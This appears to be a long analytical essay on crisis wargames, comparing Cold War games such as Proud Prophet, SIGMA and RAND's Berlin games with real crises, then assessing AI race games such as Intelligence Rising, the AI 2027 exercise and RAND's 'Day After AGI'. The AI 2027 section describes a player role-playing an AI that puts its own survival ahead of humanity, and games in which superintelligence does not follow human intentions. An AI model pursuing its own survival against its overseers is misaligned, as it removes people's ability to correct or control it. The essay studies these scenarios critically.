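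Both sides then used strategic weapons against military targets, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad. Choosing bases over cities was supposed to show restraint, but the strikes damaged cities as well. The war also spread to Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. War Room reports that the continental United States and the European Soviet Union were still untouched. Baltiysk and Kaliningrad were in the European Soviet Union, so the article presumably means the Soviet heartland. Blue's planners could have made the same distinction and believed they were sparing the Soviet homeland when Red believed they had attacked it.

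By then Western Europe and Poland were in ruins. Blue had been through the first two stages of NATO's strategy, and Weinberger ordered the third.

The accounts differ on who escalated to all-out war. The American Spectator's *The Forgotten Art of Thinking About the Bomb*, a review of Bracken's book, describes a limited American strike, a massive Soviet retaliation and then a massive American response. Karber also said that Red answered limited strikes with massive retaliation. But in War Room's detailed sequence, Red answers the nuclear artillery in kind, two more rounds of escalation follow, and Weinberger orders a general attack. Both versions could be right if Red's massive retaliation came after the strikes on the Baltic bases. Otherwise, the lessons differ, because Blue misjudged how Red would react to a small strike in the Spectator's and Karber's version but ran out of stages in its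 own plan in War Room's.

### Why the limited strikes brought no ceasefire

Blue's strikes were supposed to both damage Red's army and convey restraint, but these aims conflict. A nuclear strike large enough to halt an offensive is also large enough to threaten the other side with defeat, which gives that side a reason to use its own nuclear weapons before it loses them. RAND's European games had the same problem at lower levels of violence.

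It is also unclear what terms Red could have accepted. No public account mentions Blue offering any along with its strikes, and if it offered none, Red would have had to guess what would happen to it after it stopped fighting. A ceasefire in place would have left Soviet troops on West German soil, which Blue could hardly have wanted, while full withdrawal would have required Red to give up everything it had fought for.

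Both sides used the hotline to explain their actions, but neither trusted the other. A government that wants to end a war would send much the same message as one that wants its enemy to pause while it prepares another strike. Red had already hidden its preparations for war, so if Blue's players had discovered the deception by then, they had good reason to doubt anything Red told them. Red's messages would have been more convincing if it had also visibly weakened its own position, such as by pulling back a tank army. War Room mentions no such offer from either side. It reports that decision makers had too little time to collect and analyze information, which would have made any offer harder to check.

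The best-known sentence about this failure warns that a message its sender thinks obvious can baffle the opponent, "even in a game". War Room attributes the sentence to the after-action report. If that is right, the sentence is stronger evidence than recollections from decades later, though it does not identify the signals.

War Room also concludes that the American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine because they expected Soviet leaders to think as they did. The game could not show this, because Americans played Red too. It showed only that the Americans playing Blue and those playing Red disagreed about how Moscow would react. Red's guess was probably better, since its players included intelligence analysts. A 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise plan, which Poland released in 2005, gives that guess some support. In the plan, the Pact answers NATO nuclear strikes on Poland with a large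 number of its own.

### The same umpire, a different ending

Schelling had tried to provoke players before. A participant in one of his earlier games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that Schelling did "all kinds of horrible things" along the autobahn to Berlin to start a major crisis. American trucks and tanks came under fire, but every Blue team captain, whether American, German, British or French, wanted to negotiate. Schelling's willingness to provoke players therefore can't explain why Proud Prophet escalated so much further.

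The starting point is a more likely cause. Another veteran of the games of the early 1960s told WGBH that players then firmly believed American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other. Red teams preferred to send East German troops, and both sides tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other. In Proud Prophet, Soviet armies attacked NATO near the beginning, crossing a threshold that players would otherwise have worked hard to avoid.

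Blue's strategy probably mattered as well. The second veteran also described a game in which four NATO countries tested a procedure that set in advance what they would do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, the players agreed that its main effect was to make them argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, using the same arguments as before. Such a plan doesn't force anyone to escalate, since players can always insist that the next stage hasn't begun. But once the front in Proud Prophet had broken and nuclear weapons had failed to end the war, it was hard to deny that NATO had reached the last stage.

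War Room criticizes the decision makers for following doctrine without question. That is a little unfair to them as players, because the game's purpose was to test that doctrine. If Weinberger had abandoned NATO's strategy halfway through, he would have learned less about where it led.

### Half a billion dead

The figure of half a billion deaths goes back at least to Bracken's 2012 book, since The American Spectator's review of it gives "more than 500 million dead", though Bracken may not have been the first to publish the number. *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), by Annie Jacobsen, repeats it in a passage that cites Bracken, as does War Room, which also relies on his book. The three should therefore probably be counted as one source.

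It is also unclear where the figure came from. Control may have calculated it during play, or someone may have made a round estimate afterward. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about a billion people between them in 1983, so the figure would mean that roughly half of them died, which is plausible for an all-out war.

In a passage Milan quotes in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, Jacobsen says the players went through many different nuclear wars, with and without NATO, China or Britain, some beginning in calm and some in panic. In Jacobsen's account, all of them destroyed the United States, Russia and Europe. The after-action report, however, describes a single developing scenario.

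Many separate wars that all ended in catastrophe would be strong evidence that a nuclear war rarely stays limited, but we can learn little about the odds from a single war. Unless the redacted pages describe other wars, it is safer to rely on the after-action report and count Proud Prophet as one play.

### Did it change American strategy?

According to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey threw out many strategic concepts at once because they found them irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. War Room lists two of these concepts, launch on warning (firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed) and the early use of nuclear weapons. Bracken has also said that Weinberger's main lesson was how "woefully unprepared" the government was for a crisis.

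The game plausibly affected Weinberger, who had spent a year and a half preparing for it. It ended with his order for a general nuclear attack. There is less evidence that it changed strategy. NATO kept MC 14/3, including the option of using nuclear weapons first, until 1991. The United States kept the option of launching its missiles while under attack even longer, and in 2013 the Obama administration was still asking the Pentagon for ways to rely on it less. In October 1983 NATO's defense ministers agreed to withdraw 1,400 nuclear warheads from Europe, but that decision came out of a review that began in 1979. Reagan had already said in April 1982, more than a year before the game began, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought."

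Proud Prophet may still have had an influence. Weinberger could not rewrite NATO's strategy without the allies, and he may have changed secret war plans in ways that left no public trace. But the two men who learned from the game ran the Pentagon, so its findings did not need a senior advocate, as SIGMA's had. If they had rejected early nuclear use as firmly as Bracken suggests, some order or revised plan ought to mention it, and War Room cites none. The claim rests mainly on the word of Bracken, who was well placed to hear what Weinberger thought but not necessarily to follow what the Pentagon did about it.

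### What one play can prove

War Room argues that the outcome was not an aberration, because games in 2004 and 2018 ended similarly. It gives no details of either game, and such a list could easily leave out games that ended quietly. War Room also cites a 2022 game about Taiwan by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, which concluded that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear. That game involved only limited nuclear use, so it provides little evidence about whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

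Playing a game once is better for testing a plan than for estimating a risk, because one play can be enough to expose a flaw. NATO's second stage would work only if the enemy chose to stop, and the planners had assumed that it would. In Proud Prophet, a Red team with the best American knowledge of Soviet plans chose to go on, and Blue's strategy then offered no response except using more nuclear weapons. This is a defect in the strategy regardless of how often Soviet leaders would have made the same choice.

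The game is much weaker evidence of what the two governments would have done. Weinberger and Vessey had the final say in it, but in a real war only the president could have ordered a nuclear strike, and War Room mentions nobody who played Reagan. European leaders would have pleaded with Washington as their ports and cities were destroyed. A president free to ignore the plan might have stopped when the front stabilized, or escalated sooner. A better test of limited nuclear war would have been to replay Proud Prophet several times from the day the front stabilized, with Blue offering Red specific terms in some replays, rather than to rely on the single path the players took.

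## How the games compared with real crises

The war simulated in Proud Prophet never happened, but some of the other games can be compared with real events. Bombing failed to make North Vietnam give up, as the SIGMA games had predicted, and the games were partly right about most of what followed. RAND's European games were less accurate. In the real crises over Berlin and Cuba, leaders used secrecy and delay, which RAND's players could not, and Soviet leaders backed away sooner than the Red team did.

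### SIGMA against the war

The sustained bombing of North Vietnam began in March 1965 and ended in November 1968. The main SIGMA forecasts did unequally well over those years:

| Forecast | What happened, 1965–68 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing would not make Hanoi call off the war | Hanoi fought on throughout | Right |
| Hanoi would answer by sending more troops south | Infiltration rose steeply, but the rise began before the bombing | Right about the rise, doubtful about its cause |
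| American troops would stay for a long time, and several divisions would change little | More than 500,000 were there by 1968; they prevented defeat but did not win | Mostly right |
| Public opinion and Congress would cause trouble | Most Americans came to see the war as a mistake, but Congress kept paying for it | Partly right |
| A wider war might bring in China | China sent support troops but did not fight in the South | Untested |

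The forecast about bombing was the most accurate. Players were still arguing about it in 1966, when, according to Schneider and Ganz, Blue and Control disagreed over how bombing could bring Hanoi to negotiate. Hanoi agreed to talks in April 1968, days after Johnson stopped bombing most of North Vietnam. It evidently wanted the bombing to end, but it did not give up the South in exchange.

Infiltration into South Vietnam increased in the games, as it did in the war, where American estimates rose from about 12,000 men in 1964 to more than 50,000 in 1966. In the games, Hanoi sent more troops because Blue was bombing. But the real Hanoi government began sending whole regiments of regulars in the autumn of 1964, months before the sustained bombing, apparently hoping to win before the Americans arrived in force. Many of those soldiers would probably have gone south even without the bombing.

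The 1962 warning that American troops would be in Vietnam "for some time" was correct but vague. The last of them left in March 1973. Robert Myers's judgment after SIGMA II-64, that even five divisions would not materially change the situation, was bolder but less accurate, because American troops probably saved the Saigon government from collapse in 1965. Robert Johnson's study group had come closer. According to Kempster, it thought that attacking the North offered at best "an uncertain hope of a breather" in which Washington and Saigon might deal with their problems. American ground troops did provide such a breather, but Saigon's problems continued after it ended.

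Gallup's polls support the worry about public opinion. About a quarter of Americans called the Vietnam War a mistake in August 1965, and just over half did three years later. But the players of SIGMA II-64 had expected the trouble to come from declaring a national emergency and calling up large numbers of reserves. Johnson avoided both and relied on the draft, which let him build up the army in Vietnam without an open political fight.

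China's role is the hardest to compare with the games. China sent some 300,000 soldiers to North Vietnam during the war, mostly to repair railways and man anti-aircraft guns. That was far more than the single division in SIGMA II-64, but the soldiers China actually sent did not fight American ground forces. Blue's players had feared that China would send an army south if they invaded the North. The United States never invaded, partly because Johnson shared that fear, so nobody can say whether it was justified. Schneider and Ganz credit the games with showing that Washington could not control how the war escalated. The war did spread through Laos and grow far beyond what Johnson had wanted, but nobody used nuclear weapons and it never became a war with China.

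The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates when the bombing would start and Marines would land at Da Nang. SIGMA II-64 did open in April 1965 with Marines already at Da Nang, and the real Marines landed on March 8. But the scenario writers had put them there before the players made any moves, so the match is evidence of the writers' knowledge of American plans and isn't evidence that playing the game was useful.

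Most of the successes in the table follow from a single judgment, that Hanoi would accept almost any loss to win the South, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. A team that believed this could easily foresee more infiltration, a long American stay and a public tired of the war. Intelligence analysts had reached the same judgment without a game, so its accuracy does not show how much the games added.

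### Berlin in 1961

The 1961 Berlin games began within weeks after East Germany closed the border in Berlin that August. According to the Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961*, two teams of about four people from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department played four moves from September 8 to 11. A second game ran at Camp David from September 29 to October 1.

Khrushchev began a private correspondence with Kennedy in a letter dated September 29, the day the Camp David game began. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer working in Washington as a journalist, delivered it. A month later, American and Soviet tanks faced each other for about sixteen hours at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later said that he had asked Bolshakov to have the Soviet tanks withdrawn. The Soviet tanks pulled back first, and the American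 tanks followed. The story depends heavily on Robert Kennedy's word, but a private channel certainly existed, and RAND's teams had nothing like it.

Berlin is also the fairest comparison for the behavior of RAND's Red teams. The Soviet side was much stronger locally, as it was in RAND's scenarios. Khrushchev had threatened to end Western rights in the city by the end of the year, but he dropped the deadline in October and settled for the Wall. Red in the RAND games also wanted only small gains, yet it kept matching Blue's moves until the crisis was out of proportion to those gains.

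### Cuba in 1962

President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, but most of his advisers did not know about the promise. On October 27, 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the missiles within months if the Soviet Union took its own out of Cuba and kept the promise secret. When the Soviets tried to put the promise in writing, he handed the letter back.

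Game designers could easily add a private line between the teams, but this deal would still be hard to reproduce. A team argues out its move together, so its president cannot hide a concession from the other cabinet members. The critique at the end of the game would then reveal it to everyone within days. RAND's Blue teams had refused any such concession for fear of looking weak. Kennedy also risked looking weak, so he kept his concession secret from all but a few people.

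Kennedy also delayed on purpose. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and on October 25 he let a Soviet tanker pass through it to give Khrushchev more time. Two days later a missile in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, and Kennedy held back the retaliation his advisers had planned. RAND's players found that waiting left them with fewer options and made them look weak. This was partly because a team that waited might learn at its next move that three days had passed in the game, whereas a president can reassess after three hours.

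*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) analyzes the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with both sides practicing brinkmanship. In chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does. If something may go wrong each day, waiting gives a leader more time but also adds risk. For example, Soviet officers in Cuba fired on a U-2 without asking Moscow.

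Averch and Lavin noted that the Soviet Union did not respond to the blockade of Cuba by putting pressure on Berlin. They supposed that Soviet leaders would have found this out of proportion to their aims, which were changing under American pressure, and they thought it would have greatly increased the risk of nuclear war. Soviet recollections support their view, since Khrushchev is said to have angrily rejected the idea when a deputy foreign minister suggested it. Soviet restraint over Cuba is weaker evidence against RAND's Red teams than the Berlin crisis is, because the Soviets were the weaker side in the Caribbean.

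Private channels let leaders settle the real crises but also let them deceive each other, so better communication did not necessarily make those crises safer. Bolshakov, whose messages may have helped in Berlin, also passed on false assurances that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. Kennedy said afterward that the two governments had been "so far out of contact really" before the Cuban crisis, although their leaders had been exchanging private letters for a year.

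### Able Archer and the danger nobody chose

Players in a crisis game know they are in a crisis, and they choose their moves. But in November 1983, when no Western leader thought there was a crisis, the Soviet Union may have mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack.

Able Archer 83 ran from November 7 to 11. Staff at NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war, and no troops took part. In the scenario, NATO's first nuclear strikes failed to stop the enemy, so NATO launched more. That resembles what happened in Proud Prophet, a game played a few months earlier, but it does not independently support that game's result, because NATO's list of participants includes no enemy team that could have chosen to stop.

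Nate Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) lists features that made the exercise less routine than NATO suggested. It ended a larger series in which 170 flights under radio silence had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Commanders moved to alternate war headquarters and practiced new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Officers repeatedly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes" and had to correct themselves. Some of these features matched the signs of a coming attack that Soviet intelligence had told its officers to look for.

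How frightened the Soviets were is still disputed. The case for a serious scare depends mostly on a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, completed in 1990. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group that obtained the review, reports its evidence. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence flights, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them, and grounded most other aircraft from November 4 to 10, probably to have them ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and it thought some of their forces were preparing to preempt or counterattack.

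An American intelligence estimate of 1984 had played down the danger, and the board called it overconfident. NATO's own historian interviewed senior participants in 2006, and none remembered a scare. Their memories are weak evidence, because they could not see what Soviet air units were doing, and Washington had removed references to the Soviet response from the intelligence it shared with its allies. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became head of the Soviet General Staff in 1984, gave stronger evidence for doubting the danger. In 1990 he did not recall the name Able Archer, and he said he had felt no immediate threat of war. But he also called the larger series of exercises the most dangerous that NATO held, and said he had believed at the time that the United States might start a war.

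Both sets of evidence could be sound. Some Soviet commanders probably took real precautions against an attack, but nothing made public shows that leaders in Moscow came close to ordering one themselves. Such precautions could still have been dangerous if NATO had noticed them and responded in kind.

A crisis game would have trouble producing this situation. Blue's players would not have listed a training exercise or a slip of the tongue among their moves. Control could have introduced a scare, but only if it had thought of one. Even then, American players on Red might not have been alarmed. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he and many in his administration had taken for granted that the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable. Americans playing Soviet leaders would probably have assumed the same.

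### Do games predict?

People remember the games that resembled later events. According to the Hoover Institution, the Joint War Games Agency usually ran three or four games for senior officials each year, or about twenty between 1962 and 1967. If each had a one in ten chance of closely resembling some later event by luck, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one did. This is a good reason to discount isolated matches, such as the MIT students' anticipation of the Algerian revolt. Luck is a less likely explanation for SIGMA's forecast about bombing, which came up in several games and for reasons that the players could explain.

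Players may also act more boldly than they would in office, since nobody dies in a game. Blue's planned air strikes on China in SIGMA II-64 look like an example, as the government never attacked China. Blue also called up reserves, and the government called up almost none, but here the players acted much as they would have in office. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs recommended a large call-up in July 1965, and the game missed the actual outcome because it did not include Johnson, who refused. Another difference, according to Averch and Lavin, is that nobody in a game resists, undercuts or diverts a decision once a team has made it.

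The hardest problem is that a warning can't be tested if the government heeds it. If fear of China kept American troops out of North Vietnam, the record can't show whether that fear prevented a disaster. Historians can check SIGMA's forecast about bombing only because the government ignored it.

The Pentagon made little effort to find out what its games were worth. Shubik and Brewer (1972), in *Models, Simulations, and Games*, surveyed 132 of the roughly 450 models, simulations and games in use at the Defense Department. About half had never had an outside review, and only one had a mainly political or diplomatic purpose. Most of the others were computer models of weapons and forces, so the survey's harshest findings do not apply directly to crisis games. Shubik and Brewer left open whether crisis games did anything "besides entertainment", but they suspected that free-form games deserved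 more prominence because they were the most likely to produce new insights and seldom cost more than $10,000, not counting the players' time. In *Reviews of Selected Books and Articles on Gaming and Simulation*, they criticized a popular book on games for making many claims without enough evidence, including that games could help forecast how people would respond to events.

Brewer (1974) argued in *Gaming* that planners generally cannot use a game to identify the single most likely outcome, let alone its date, but can use it to see which outcomes are plausible and what they depend on. He thought this use had been neglected before the Cuban crisis, when officials discovered that bombing the missile sites looked much worse than it had in their contingency plans and that they had few other options ready. One of the more accurate forecasts he mentions, about the Middle East from 1968 to 1973,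 came from a scenario that a single author had written for a simulation and, as with the Marines at Da Nang, not from playing the game.

Brewer wanted researchers to routinely compare old games with later events. If a game's assumptions about an opponent kept producing wrong results, designers would know to change those assumptions. He admitted that his own comparison had been rather unsystematic.

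In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green ran a more controlled test. He gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked how each had ended. People relying on their own judgment were right 28 percent of the time and game theorists 37 percent. When other participants acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, 64 percent of the endings matched the real ones. This is the best reason to think that playing out a conflict can add something to thinking about it. But the conflicts were mostly disputes over matters such as pay and business, and the participants chose from short lists of possible outcomes. Leaders in a superpower crisis have no such list, and one written in advance would probably have left out the settlement that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

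## Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI

Historians can check the SIGMA games against a real war, but nobody can yet check a game about AGI this way. In Intelligence Rising, one of the better documented AGI games, players run governments and technology companies through a decade or more of competition over AI. After 43 games, its facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilizing and that rivals have to cooperate to avoid catastrophe. They may well be right, but the game's rules account for some of the racing and much of the need to cooperate.

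### One round of play

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a version with eight players in four teams. The American and Chinese governments each had a president and a defense chief. Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese company Tencent each had a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory.

A round takes about half an hour and represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses two actions, at least one of which must be public. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide briefing for players, a team can use "hard power" for military action, "soft power" to shape opinion and laws, or "cyber power" to attack and defend computer systems. It can also spend its budget on hiring or on strengthening these powers.

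Each team also assigns its researchers, which the game calls "talent", to projects on a technology tree, a chart of possible advances in which a team must complete earlier ones before attempting later ones. Teams can keep their research secret. All teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator acting as umpire then resolves all the actions at once.

Dice determine whether research succeeds. A team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, and a five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, a team with three units has a 70 percent chance and a team with four has an 80 percent chance. In the briefing, a general language model gives its developer an extra unit of talent, so an early success slightly improves the odds of the next one. The model also lets its developer pursue automated propaganda, which adds to soft power, and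 a product that earns money.

A team can win by safely developing AGI, or a set of AI services that together are roughly equivalent to AGI. It can also win by keeping one of its powers, or its budget, three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

### From free-form play to a technology tree

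The game grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One of the three was Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The session "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Avin and two colleagues ran free-form versions until mid-2019. Players chose their own roles, such as health ministries, arms makers and campaign groups, and could attempt anything they had time for. The facilitators asked for realism but did not want players to be too cautious, so they wanted about one action in ten to be something the player thought only 10 percent likely.

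In one of these games, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1 percent unemployment and a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Several sources said somebody had built AGI, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent. The facilitator decided how fast the technology advanced, so the ending reflected the facilitator's view of AI as well as the players' choices.

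More than thirty events of this kind, with between 3 and 70 participants, covered subjects from espionage to religion. The games had so little in common that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns in them. In September 2019 they and other researchers spent five days in Oxford building the first structured version, with fixed teams, numerical resources and the technology tree. An online version followed in 2020, with a simpler tree of two lanes divided into numbered levels.

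CSER reports that the new rules made games more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully and required less expertise from the facilitator. The lower demand on facilitators is important because few people know enough about both AI and geopolitics to improvise a believable response to any move. The new rules also narrowed the game by removing the roles of campaigners, international bodies and most governments, although players could still propose new organizations during play, and some did.

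The technology tree also created a new difficulty because some players could not cope with the growing number of available technologies. They picked at random, settled for something good enough, or aimed at a single distant technology. Avin and colleagues admit that the rules are partly responsible, but they think real decision makers could face the same problem if AI speeds up its own development.

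The structured game has fixed rules for research and for tracking each team's resources, but players can try any political move they can think of. The designers therefore combined elements that RAND's mathematicians and social scientists had kept in separate games.

### Companies as players

Hogan and Brennen group most tabletop exercises with the open-ended games that grew out of RAND's Social Science Division. Intelligence Rising fits that description in several ways. Teams commit to moves without seeing their rivals', choose which actions to keep secret, and hear the results from an umpire. In the closing discussion, the facilitator reveals what was hidden, and players can record disagreements with the umpire's rulings. The designers may not have taken any of this directly from RAND, since Avin and colleagues trace the tradition to Prussian wargames.

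Intelligence Rising departs from RAND's practice on time and chance. William Jones advised setting a crisis no more than two years ahead and not using dice to settle uncertain points. Intelligence Rising often covers ten to fourteen years and uses dice throughout. The dice are easier to defend, because nobody can say when a research project will succeed, and an umpire who decided this alone would be deciding the outcome of the race. The long rounds are a greater drawback, because a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis would begin and end within a single round, so the game can't show how leaders would manage one from day to day.

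Intelligence Rising's largest addition to the Cold War format is its company teams. Cold War games did not need a player for the firms that built nuclear weapons, because governments owned the weapons and decided when to use them. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government that wants to direct their use has to bargain with the companies, regulate them or take them over. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, all the players sit on a single American government committee, so they can discuss companies but nobody plays one. In Intelligence Rising, a company team can refuse a president's request, keep its research secret or make a deal with a foreign rival.

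Avin and colleagues wanted to see how companies would weigh risky basic research against products that earn money, and to what extent governments would pay for damage done by their national champions. They observed stable alliances between governments and companies in the same country, and also between the heads of competing laboratories. A Cold War game with only government teams could not have produced an alliance between laboratory heads.

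The company roles are harder to play well. Most participants had some idea of what an American president can do, but many knew little about running a technology company or an AI laboratory. RAND's social scientists dealt with a similar problem by choosing players who had lived in the countries they represented. The equivalent here would be to recruit players from AI companies. CSER says that leading AI laboratories and successive groups of doctoral students in AI have used the game. However, a group from one laboratory would still have to guess how a Chinese competitor thinks.

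### What the facilitators concluded

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play. An expert in eliciting judgments led the three senior facilitators through a structured review of what they had seen. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports the results, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) published a journal version under the same title.

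In their account, races to advanced AI destabilize the world of the game, and international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reach international agreements, but these often come under strain. Cybersecurity matters a great deal because a team that cannot protect its research may lose its lead. Unexpected crises can change the course of a game dramatically. Companies and their governments have trouble reconciling their interests, which gives a government reason to tighten its control as a company's technology becomes more valuable. In the earlier free-form games, some players had taxed technology companies or broken them up.

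The 2019 paper gives more detail on how racing and cooperation developed, though it draws on only a small number of structured games. In almost all of them, players invested as much as they could in more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had already proved dangerous. Cooperation on safety was easier when it began early, when players were already inclined toward it, or when they saw a common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe system close to completion. Teams facing such a threat sometimes forgave one another's spying, sabotage and poaching of staff.

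This late cooperation resembles that of Kennedy and Khrushchev over Cuba, where both leaders became more willing to compromise as the danger grew. Relying on it would be a poor plan for AI, though, because it works only if the accident is survivable and the players recognize an unsafe system before someone finishes it.

### How much of the race comes from the rules

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstates the case in saying that the project "validates" the growing alarm that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The briefing requires each team to assign all of its talent every turn, either to basic research or to products and capabilities. Teams can favor products over new technologies, but they can't leave their researchers idle. If the same rule applied in most of the 43 games, it partly forced steady technical progress.

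The winning conditions also encourage haste. Suppose a team is about to finish AGI and thinks its system has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe. Another round of safety work would cut the risk to 10 percent, but a rival might finish first. Finishing now gives the team a 60 percent chance of winning. Waiting gives it a 90 percent chance if the rival is still behind and none if the rival has finished. A team that cares only about winning should therefore rush whenever the rival's chance of finishing first is above one in three. A team that would be equally happy to see the rival succeed safely has no reason to rush, as long as the rival's system is no riskier than its own.

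Real governments and companies may well care about winning as much as the first team does, in which case the rule is realistic. But the designers put that motive into the game, so we can't learn how strong it is in reality by watching players act on it. Much the same applies to cooperation. Everyone in the game loses if one team's AGI is unsafe, so players who understand the rules will see that they need some agreement on safety. That result is not evidence that unsafe AGI would be a catastrophe for everyone in reality.

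The facilitators' review also leaves out games with a "policy tree", a chart of possible AI policies that the designers added in 2023. Players in the 43 games therefore had a map of the technology but had to work out most of the agreements themselves. This may have made research look like the obvious next step and regulation look vague. The designers could test this by giving similar groups the same scenario with and without the policy tree and comparing how early each group cooperates.

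Some of the findings are harder to attribute to the rules, since nothing in the briefing makes players forgive sabotage after an accident or makes their agreements fragile. These findings are worth taking seriously as possibilities, but the facilitators who reported them had also designed the game and ruled on its moves. CSER also lists making the risks of transformative AI feel more plausible among the game's purposes, which is reasonable for a training exercise but makes independent evidence more important.

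The game also has to move quickly to reach transformative AI before its politics become unrecognizable. In 2019 Avin and colleagues called this pace an assumption "in no way certain" and said they explained it to players after every game. The assumption looks much more reasonable now. The form of the tree is still open to question, because it divides progress into known steps and, in the 2019 version, makes researchers the scarce resource. A race limited mainly by computing power might give governments different ways to interfere, such as cutting off a rival's supply of chips.

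The facilitators have surveyed participants before and after play, which could show whether the game changes their beliefs. CSER said that publications based on these evaluations would appear "shortly", and in 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still called the evaluations forthcoming. None seems to have been published since. A good result would show that the game teaches well, but not whether real governments would behave like its players.

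### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs a more free-form exercise based on its scenario "AI 2027". It takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. The project has run it more than thirty times, and players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

Play begins in April 2027, in a scenario where an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen the model weights. The designers start there because they think it is the last point they can predict with much confidence and they expect governments to consider extreme measures soon afterward. Each half-hour round covers a few months, so players can follow a crisis more closely than in Intelligence Rising.

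Someone also plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking this role in a game with about a dozen people, whose roles included a president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the whole AI safety community. Dice determined the AI's values. Adler's character would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. A human player gives the AI a point of view that an umpire might neglect. But Adler thought his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be, so the exercise may underestimate what such a system could do.

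Most games end with superintelligence, and the AI follows human intentions in some of them but not others. Governments sometimes fail to act, ceding power to the leading company. The project reports cyberattacks in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a third world war in a few, but gives no exact counts.

The arrival of superintelligence is a weak finding, because the scenario sets the pace at which the AI's abilities grow. Cyberattacks are also unsurprising in a game that opens with stolen model weights. The split between safe and unsafe AI depends partly on dice rolls. The wars are better evidence about the players, since the scenario does not require them, but without a record of what led to each one, it is hard to tell whether they resulted from the players' judgment or the umpire's.

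The exercise and the "AI 2027" scenario are not independent evidence for each other either. More than a dozen earlier exercises informed the scenario, and the current exercise starts from a point within it. If the designers misjudged how quickly AI would improve or how China would respond, both could contain the same mistake.

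## RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, the players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. They have two hours to recommend a response to a crisis over advanced AI. Intelligence Rising has a team for China, but in these exercises China's actions come from a script. The exercises are a good way to find out what American officials would argue about and wish they had prepared, but they provide very little evidence of how China would react.

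### Two turns in two hours

RAND adapted the format from its "Day After" exercises of the 1990s, which it had used to study nuclear proliferation. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a version about attacks on computer networks, set around 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. RAND ran this version six times between January and June 1995 and refined it along the way.

A "Day After AGI" session has 10 to 16 players. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means for American security, go through courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do the same. At the end they reconsider their first recommendations. Some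 groups also work out what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

Players need no preparation, and the role-play is light. Someone playing the treasury secretary speaks for the department's interests but does not have to imitate any real secretary. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, within the range William Jones recommended for Cold War games, and anything it does not change stays as it is in the real world.

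By the autumn of 2025, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, using more than 1,400 player hours, according to its researcher Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Four reports on the series cover 46 runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 of these, in which players worried that AGI would put people out of work faster than safety nets could support them. The other 20 dealt more directly with national security.

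### The Robot Insurgency scenario

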